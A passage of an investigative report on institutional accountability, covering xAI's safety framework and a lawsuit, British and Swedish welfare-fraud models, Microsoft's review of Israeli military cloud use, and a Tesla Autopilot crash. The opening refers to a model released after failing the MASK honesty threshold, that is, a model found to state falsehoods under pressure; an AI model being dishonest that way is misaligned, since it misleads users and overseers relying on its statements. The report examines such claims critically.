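The new framework follows the structure of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and parts of it are stricter than the old framework. xAI must now evaluate models before public release and carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it can no longer cite a clause that lets benefits outweigh a bad result. Dropping MASK is also easy to defend, given critics' doubts about it as a safety measure.

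xAI has not replaced the honesty threshold with anything measurable. In August 2025 it said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but ten months later it had none. It now refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". OpenAI had moved to similar language about acceptable risk a month earlier. xAI's current framework would not clearly forbid releasing Grok Code Fast 1 today with the same score.

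### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The published documents do not show who approved the release, or whether anyone at xAI noticed that the model had failed the test. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has since given an account of the company in those weeks, but so far it is only an allegation.

Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight drafted, he joined xAI in April 2024 and moved to its safety team full-time in July 2025. His manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him on 15 September, in the week he was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders. Kim says this was retaliation for his repeated warnings that Grok was biased and might help people make weapons.

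Kim alleges that in or around August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of "Grok Code 1" to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Ba allegedly indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. The name and date suggest that "Grok Code 1" is Grok Code Fast 1.

Kim's lawyers do not say which aspects Ba misdescribed, to whom, which tests the law required, what Musk did, or how Kim knows, and they quote no document. They also do not mention MASK or xAI's framework, even though the framework promised that staff could report breaches of it without retaliation. The allegation may concern a separate failing from the one AI Lab Watch found.

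Another passage, if accurate, might help explain the missed threshold. Kim says that three days before the firing, Musk told him Ba had been unable to name any rubric the company used to evaluate its models. This is Kim's report of Musk's report of a conversation with Ba, so it deserves little weight on its own. A better witness might be Dan Hendrycks, who was xAI's safety adviser and is one of MASK's authors. According to the complaint, he argued by phone against the firing while it was happening.

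Kim has something to gain, since he is seeking damages, including for shares he says he lost, and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His account may still be true, but these interests are a reason to wait for documents or other witnesses.

The defendants have said very little. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment. In October Kim testified about his concerns to the New York City Council. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reported that a SpaceX government relations manager told the same hearing that she did not know about his dismissal, and that the council's speaker said afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath. By early December neither company appeared to have publicly addressed the claim about EU testing, though they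 may have answered it in court filings. The closest thing to xAI's side is in the complaint, where Ba tells Kim that the safety project was "not working out".

A judgment may not settle the matter either, because Kim's five legal claims are about his dismissal and the court could decide them all without determining what Ba said about the model. But if the case reaches discovery, Kim's lawyers could demand records and ask Ba under oath what xAI told European regulators in August 2025 and who had seen the MASK score by then.

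## Welfare fraud models in Britain and Sweden

OpenAI and xAI published both their promises and the evidence against them. Government agencies that use AI to detect welfare fraud publish much less, because they fear that fraudsters will learn to evade it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said its model was fair, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency said its model was lawful, but both withheld the figures. Outsiders still obtained some of them, in Britain through a freedom-of-information request and in Sweden from a body that oversees the agency.

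### The British model and the department's assurance

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to make every claimant attend an appointment before it paid an advance. Fraud became a serious problem after it let people apply online. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

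DWP has used a machine learning model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department describes the model in a public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Its staff trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. The model uses the details of each new claim to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the risk is high, a DWP employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the payment. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model scores around a million people a year.

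MPs on the Public Accounts Committee worried about bias. According to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*, Neil Couling, the department's director general for fraud, promised them that analysts who did not run the system would oversee the checks. He said the next annual accounts would include publishable analyses so that Parliament could "see for itself". But DWP's 2024 annual report said only that the results of its fairness analysis did not present "any immediate concerns". The department had not published the results, as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* pointed out, so MPs had to rely on DWP's assessment of its own system.

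### The redacted analysis of 2024

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the 11-page analysis, which DWP had carried out in February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's analysts compared how often the model referred people from different groups for checks, and how those referrals turned out. They found a "statistically significant" disparity in both for every characteristic they tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality.

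A statistically significant difference, whether large or small, is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain. DWP had blacked out details showing which age groups the model was more likely to target wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. Officials said this was to stop people gaming the system.

DWP concluded that the disparities did not lead to "any immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment". Its main reason was that a human always makes the decision. It also expected some disparity by age and disability, because claimants over 25 and disabled claimants tend to receive higher payments. It had not tested for disparities by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but had no immediate concerns about those either, since the same safeguards protected everyone.

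The analysis does not strictly contradict the assurance, because whether a disparity is a "concern" is a judgement, and DWP recorded the disparities and the judgement in the same document. The annual report is harder to defend, because in it DWP gave MPs the judgement without the disparities. The assurance was unsupported on race and sex, because a safeguard that applies to everyone can still work less well for some people, and DWP had not checked for this.

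Critics also had to guess at what the redactions concealed. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* stated that the system had discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities. The released pages were not enough to establish this for disabled people, and DWP's figures for the following year suggest the opposite.

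### The fuller figures of 2025

In July 2025 DWP published a complete assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP calculated the share of requests that the model rated high risk, and the share of those high-risk requests that a caseworker then refused, which DWP counts as correct referrals. It divided each rate by the corresponding rate for the largest group, so a result of 1 means that the two groups had the same rate. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

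| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
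| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is striking but not very informative, because people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit and made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. More troubling, the model was nearly three times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were little more than half as likely to be correct. DWP accepted that for such groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain the model. But it found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running.

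DWP treats a result as good if both ratios fall on the same side of 1. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also more often correct, the department takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. But the test doesn't account for the size of the ratios. Couples passed because both of their ratios were below 1, even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and those referrals were only a quarter as likely to be correct.

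A referral also counts as "correct" simply because a caseworker refused the claim. If caseworkers were harsher on some groups, the model would look more accurate for those groups than it was.

DWP also tested less than it appeared to have tested in 2024. It said that age was now the only protected characteristic it could measure, out of those on which the Equality Act forbids discrimination. Fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model flagged had given usable answers to the optional equality questions, and DWP does not analyse such data below that threshold. It warned readers not to treat reported illness as a stand-in for disability, or a joint claim as one for marriage. It also wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but the Act defines race as including nationality.

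The 70 per cent rule is sensible, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But neither analysis tested race or sex. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint to MPs that DWP may have built systems "untestable for discrimination".

### How an accurate model can burden one group

The nationality figures are difficult to judge. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but caseworkers refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. DWP could reasonably argue that the higher referral rate reflected a higher rate of fraud. It also notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request that appears to come from a foreign national may not. An honest foreign claimant might still feel unfairly treated, and an invented example shows why both could be right.

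Suppose 10,000 people apply for a payment, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A model flags 520 of them for checks.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent applicants | 160 | 80 |
| Honest applicants | 7,840 | 1,920 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged but honest | 240 | 150 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 25% |
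| Share of honest applicants flagged | 3.1% | 7.8% |

The model is wrong about 500 of the 10,000 applicants, flagging 390 honest people and missing 110 fraudulent ones, so its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an honest person in group B is about two and a half times as likely to face a check as an honest person in group A.

The overall accuracy does not show this because it mostly reflects the thousands of honest people the model does not flag. A model that flagged nobody would be useless but 97.6 per cent accurate.

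Much of the gap arises because group B's fraud rate in this example is twice group A's. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot make its flags equally reliable in both groups and also flag the same share of honest people in each, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. An agency will tend to care about reliable flags because wasted checks cost it money, while an honest claimant cares about the chance of being checked unnecessarily.

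The British nationality figures follow the same pattern. If the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those referrals were no more likely to be correct, it also sent non-UK nationals for needless checks more than twice as often per request.

### What the caseworker can and cannot put right

DWP relies heavily on the caseworker, whom it calls "the ultimate safeguard". Caseworkers do not see a risk score, and nobody tells them that the model picked a request. DWP also sends them some randomly chosen requests, including some the model rated low risk, so that they do not assume every file is suspicious.

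Computer Weekly noted that the 2024 analysis did not mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust computer output. DWP did not respond before publication when Computer Weekly asked whether it had assessed this bias. Hiding the source of a referral from caseworkers is a decent precaution, and the 2025 figures suggest that they do not simply refuse every request referred to them, since they refused couples' requests far less often than single people's. Caseworkers may still guess that most of the files they receive were not chosen at random, and DWP has not said what share are.

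But a caseworker can only correct a decision about payment. By the time the caseworker approves an honest claimant's request, the model has already flagged that person for a check, so the safeguard does not address the complaint that the model flags some groups too often.

How much this matters depends on how a check affects the claimant. According to DWP, the median delay for people whom the model flagged and a caseworker then approved was one day, the same as for its other fraud controls. People whose requests DWP declines can ask again, and their main claim continues separately. For most people that is a mild burden. But people ask for advances because they cannot pay their bills, so a long delay could be serious. The median does not show how long the longest waits were, and DWP did not break the delays down by group.

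Most of the people the model flags are probably honest. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or 7.5 per cent, and says the model is 2.9 times better than random selection at finding fraud. If fraudulent requests are about average in size, then at most 22 per cent of referrals are correct. This calculation is rough, but the department has not released the number of referrals, which would allow a better one.

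### The British model since the assessment

DWP defends the model partly by its results, which were small. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Caseworkers had refused about 7,000 requests that it flagged. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. When Trendall asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, DWP did not clarify.

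Nobody outside the department has publicly tested the model since. In August 2024 the Public Law Project (2024), acting for a charity called the Work Rights Centre, sent DWP a formal warning of legal action, arguing that the department's use of automation to screen advances was unlawful. No judgment appears to have followed.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the matter and closed it in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it said that classified information DWP had shown it gave it assurance that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". It concluded that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

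That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a model that isn't given a person's nationality can still pick out foreigners from details that tend to go with it, such as a short work history in the country. DWP's own figures show that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred. The disparity might fall mainly on people from outside Europe, which would fit the watchdog's conclusion, but DWP has not published separate figures for European and non-European nationals.

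The department had promised to measure the disparities again after retraining. It reported to MPs on the model's effectiveness assessment in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September.

Trendall found the model still in use in April 2026, and DWP does not appear to have announced its withdrawal since. In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, with rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This could be literally true while the advances model was running, because that model screens requests for advances rather than whole claims, and sends them to a caseworker rather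 than a fraud investigator. A casual reader might still conclude from the reply that the model was no longer in use.

In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department again said that staff would make all the decisions.

### How journalists obtained the Swedish data

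Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency disclosed even less than DWP. In November 2024, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of a model the agency used to check claims for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency investigated the applicants with the highest risk scores.

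Lighthouse Reports writes in its published method that the agency refused its requests for information for three years, beginning in October 2021. The agency would not say how many people the model had flagged or whether it had trained the model on random samples. The reporters eventually asked for information they knew was in the agency's annual reports, and the agency refused that too, calling it confidential. One senior official accidentally copied a reporter into an email that read "let's hope we are done with him!"

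The reporters then asked the ISF, an independent inspectorate that supervises the agency, for the data behind its 2018 report on the model. That report had concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment, a conclusion the agency had rejected. The ISF gave the reporters the dataset that the agency had refused to release.

The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether it found a mistake in each application. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The analysis depended on the random group to estimate how often each kind of applicant made mistakes, and outsiders in Britain have no comparable data.

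### What the Swedish figures show

Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet applied six measures of fairness. The table shows the results for three: how often the model flagged people in a group, how often it flagged people in that group who had made no mistake, and how often its flags were correct.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Flagged despite making no mistake | Flags that found a mistake |
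|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women over 1.5 times as likely | Women over 1.7 times as likely | Men's 1.08 times as likely |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Foreign nearly 2.5 times as likely | Foreign 2.4 times as likely | Foreign 1.20 times as likely |
| Without and with a degree | Without over 3.3 times as likely | Without over 3 times as likely | Without 1.19 times as likely |
| Below and above median income | Below 2.97 times as likely | Below over 3 times as likely | Below 1.09 times as likely |

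The case against the model is strongest for women. It selected them more often than men, which nothing in the data justifies. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags on women were slightly less reliable.

The measures conflict for the other groups, much as in the invented example. Flags on people with a foreign background were more often correct than flags on people with a Swedish background, so the agency could have argued that the model was, if anything, too lenient on them. But people with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as people with a Swedish background who had made none. Lighthouse published both results. It also compared each group's share of the people the model flagged with its share of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes. By that measure, the model flagged all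 four disadvantaged groups too often.

The reporters estimated the error rates by assuming that the model had scored all 977,730 people who applied in 2017 and projecting the make-up of that population from the random sample. They resampled the data 10,000 times to check that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so the ratios compare small risks. The data were seven years old at publication, and the agency refused to release newer figures, the code or the list of inputs. The reporters also could not combine characteristics, for example to see how the model treated women with a foreign background.

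### The agency's own fairness test and its defence

Through a freedom-of-information request, the reporters obtained a description of a fairness test that the agency had designed after the inspectorate's criticism. The test first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. The model fails this step only if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. The agency runs a second step only if the model fails the first. This step compares the group's share of the model's selections with its share of the mistakes found, and allows a gap of up to 10 points. Even a model that fails both steps can go ahead if the legal department approves.

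The model passed when Lighthouse applied this test to the 2017 data. It failed the first step only for people with higher education, whose share had halved, and it passed the second step for them. Lighthouse calculated that the first step would let the model select almost four times as many women as men. Like DWP, the agency had written its own definition of fairness, and that definition allowed large disparities.

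The agency did not dispute the reporters' findings or method. It argued that being investigated is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. When the reporters asked why, in that case, it had created a fairness test for how people are selected for investigation, it replied that doing so was "appropriate". It confirmed that it used the test but would not release any results, saying they could help fraudsters.

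The agency's main reason for secrecy was fraud, but its fraud figures were unreliable. It estimated that parents deliberately defrauded this scheme of 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year. However, its caseworkers had only counted wrongly paid days in a random sample of applications, and the agency labelled every application with two or more such days as fraud without investigating intent. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraud, whereas a cut-off of four days would have classed just over 6 per cent as fraud.

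The agency had also told Computer Weekly in November 2024 that the system operated "in full compliance with Swedish law". The 2017 data do not contradict this, because they concern an earlier period and a statistical disparity is not in itself a breach of the law. But the agency withheld the newer results that might have supported its claim.

### Why the Swedish regulator never ruled

In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into how the agency used personal data to select parents for checks and whether this was lawful. IMY's opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons for the inquiry.

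The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to resume. The regulator, IMY, closed the case on 18 November. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) states that the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended, so there was no need to investigate further. IMY did not decide whether the model had been lawful during the years the agency used it.

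The agency did not concede that the model was unfair. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that the agency had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency did not plan to bring the model back because employers now send it records of parents' absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

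## Microsoft's review of Israeli military use of its cloud

The British and Swedish agencies withheld figures they had on their own models, but a company that rents out computing power may not have such figures, because its customers run the systems. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. Four months later it stopped providing some services to the military, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

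### The "no evidence" statement

Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rent storage, computing power and AI services in the company's data centres. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's contracts with Israel.

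Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 May in an unsigned blog post. It had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for "additional fact-finding", and the work included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft said it had found no evidence "to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI "to target or harm people" in Gaza. It also said it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct, which require human oversight and forbid unlawful harm. It said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments.

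Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its reviews therefore covered neither.

This was candid but incomplete. The post did not mention what turned out to be the most important limit, that Microsoft avoids looking at the files its customers store on Azure, so a reader would naturally infer that the reviewers could see what the ministry was doing there.

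Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released its report. The company did not tell them whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, and it declined to explain how its AI models helped to sort intelligence that the military used to select targets. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, demanded the full report. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after he helped organise a vigil for Palestinians, called the company's statement a "PR stunt". Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, was more impressed, because few technology companies had set out so clearly the terms they imposed on governments.

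### What the leaked documents showed

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian for some parts of the story and on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence for others.

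| Question | Leaked documents | Interviews | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much data was there? | 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, with less in Ireland and Israel | The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour" | Microsoft later found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands |
| What was it? | No way to tell how much belonged to Unit 8200 | Recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls | Microsoft was unaware of any surveillance of civilians |
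| Did Microsoft's leaders back the project? | Satya Nadella, the chief executive, called the partnership "critical" at a meeting in 2021 | The unit's commander boasted of his connection with Nadella | Nadella attended for ten minutes, and claims that leaders supported the surveillance project are false |
| What was it for? | No explicit final goal | Planning airstrikes in Gaza and making arrests in the West Bank | The military said it followed international law |

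The journalists equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio. This figure illustrates the scale but is not a count of recordings. It assumes that all the data is audio, at roughly 58 megabytes an hour, but dozens of Israeli units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so some of the data may be of other kinds. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a lower figure, up to 8,000 terabytes, which may refer to the surveillance archive alone.

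The summaries of the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians. +972 Magazine takes this as a sign that Microsoft cared little about their privacy, but the omission also fits Microsoft's account that the meeting was about cybersecurity and that the unit wanted to test Azure's protection. Other documents show a close relationship with the unit, which Microsoft expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. One document described daily contact. In May, Microsoft had called its dealings with the ministry "a standard commercial relationship". It later said it offered special protections to many customers, including retailers and financial firms.

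Several of the intelligence sources defended the archive, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The military first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it stated that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with" it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, unless "working with" means a closer relationship than that of customer and supplier.

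None of the published documents shows that Microsoft's AI chose targets. The military built its own targeting systems. One of them, Lavender, scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that intercepted calls were among the factors. The military could therefore have stored and translated a call on Azure, then used it in Lavender to help single someone out. Three intelligence sources said the military had used the archive of calls to plan lethal strikes, but the journalists published no record tracing a particular strike to it.

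Even a full record might not have settled whether Microsoft's statement in May was true, because Microsoft never said what it meant by "to target." If Azure translates a call and an officer uses the translation to plan an airstrike, most readers would probably say that Azure was used to target a person, but a company could argue that the officer and the targeting system did the targeting.

### The second review and the suspension

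Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August 2025, this time naming the outside law firm, Covington & Burling, which would work with technical consultants. Microsoft accepted that the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations" and that Microsoft's terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance. Later that month, protesters entered the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Globes' *Microsoft president* quotes Smith as saying that some of the reporting "needs to be tested".

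On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

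According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report, the review had "determined" that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith did not go that far. He also did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not tell AP whether it was Unit 8200. The company also would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions it has.

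The suspension may have come too late to have much effect. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August article and that it planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official told AP that the military's operational capabilities would suffer "no damage". Nasr called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win", but complained that most of the contract remained in place.

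### Why the first review found nothing

Smith said that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. For the second review, the company relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Such records can show how much storage a customer rents, where that storage is and which AI services the customer pays for, but generally not whether the files are phone calls, whose calls they are or what an officer does after listening to them.

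Microsoft has good reason for this rule, since hospitals, banks and foreign governments would be reluctant to put confidential files on Azure if Microsoft's staff could open them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But a supplier with such a rule can also truthfully report finding no evidence of misuse when it lacks the access needed to find any.

Such a report is more reassuring if the review was likely to detect a breach. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before a review there is an even chance that a customer is breaking the rules. If the review would catch nine breaches out of ten, finding nothing reduces the chance of a breach from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it would catch only one in ten, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 47 per cent. The reviewers could honestly write "we found no evidence" in either case.

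Limited access doesn't fully explain the May result, though. The second review followed the same rule about customers' files and still found evidence in Microsoft's own records, some of which probably existed during the first review. Before Microsoft's May statement, AP had reported on internal company data that tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

The August investigation gave Microsoft a much more specific question to examine. A large storage bill from a defence ministry doesn't look unusual until someone reports that the stored files are intercepted calls. Smith came close to conceding this when he thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

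Under the four tests, the leak did not contradict Microsoft's claim that its first reviewers had found no evidence, since no published document shows that they had found any. But the company's belief that it had kept its human rights commitments was unsupported. It rested partly on a review in which the reviewers probably could not see what the ministry stored on Azure, and Microsoft had not told readers this.

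### Who at Microsoft knew

The first reviewers relied heavily on interviews with employees, so it matters what those employees knew and disclosed. An intelligence source told the journalists that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing. They did know it was audio and that the military had run out of space for it. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported in August 2025 that Microsoft's leaders feared staff in Israel had hidden key details from them.

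In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The report, *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, said Microsoft had put the subsidiary under the management of Microsoft France. The Decoder, summarising the Globes report, said several managers from the subsidiary's governance division had also left. It said the investigation had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

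Microsoft gave a different account in public, in a blog post that said Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth under him (The National, 2026). No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the departure as a sign that someone could lose their job for breaking the company's human rights commitments, but objected that the public had to infer the connection.

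If local managers concealed what they knew, that would help explain why the first review failed. It would not entirely excuse headquarters, whose most senior executives had met the unit's commander in 2021. They knew that a military intelligence agency was interested in Azure, which was reason enough to ask what it would store there if they did not already know.

### The final report of 2026

In August 2025 Microsoft promised to publish the second review's factual findings. In June 2026 it released a short final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft said there that Covington's findings "remain the same" as those Smith announced in September 2025, and repeated them in two sentences. The report does not give the amount of storage, identify the AI services or specify whether the files were phone calls. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that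 its use was within the terms, but the report does not include the ministry's answer or mention the departures in Israel.

Microsoft set out five improvements. It is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and it will review its policies periodically as circumstances change. It is also giving employees more guidance and has opened a channel for them to report misuse anonymously. The fifth is a review of how it manages staff with security clearances in some countries. Microsoft doesn't explain what prompted this, but an employee with a clearance may learn things that the law forbids them to tell headquarters, even in an internal interview.

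The report leaves the rule against looking at customers' files unchanged. The anonymous channel might help, because a worried engineer may know what a customer is doing even when the billing records don't show it. Employees with clearances might still be unable to use it.

After the partial suspension, Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which the organisation joined Amnesty International and other groups in asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that the protest organisers were still calling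 on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military in August 2026.

The ministry has been reducing its reliance on Microsoft anyway. The Decoder, citing Globes, reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for products such as desktop software. Military technology units had already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel under Nimbus, a government programme meant to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

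## Tesla's driver assistance and the crash data recovered by an outside expert

Tesla routinely collects data from the cars it sells. After a fatal crash in Florida in April 2019, a Tesla Model S sent the company a detailed record of the moments leading up to the crash. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it had never received this record. Experts working for the victims recovered a copy from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had held the data since the crash.

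The lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is often cited as proof that Tesla's cars broke the rules, that its marketing misled drivers and that it hid evidence. The evidence for these three accusations differs a good deal.

### What a carmaker certifies

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and attaches a label saying so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, does not approve a model before it goes on sale. In Europe, a national authority must approve a new type of car first. Once a model is on sale, NHTSA tests a sample of cars, investigates complaints and can order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect that no standard covers.

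The standards cover things like brakes, lights, seat belts and crash protection. When Tesla built the car in this case, they did not cover driver-assistance software. Carmakers could decide for themselves what to call the software, which roads it would steer on, how it would check that the driver was paying attention and when it would brake for an obstacle. NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2024, but it applies only to future cars.

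No standard existed for recording data from automated driving either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, had asked for one. Fortune (2018) reported that NHTSA was working on a standard with industry groups and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs never identified a driver-monitoring regulation it had broken. That is a weak defence, because no such regulation existed. The plaintiffs' case did not depend on a breach of federal standards, and nothing in the main court rulings suggests that Tesla's certification was false. But a buyer could learn almost nothing from the certification about whether the driver-assistance software was safe.

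### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

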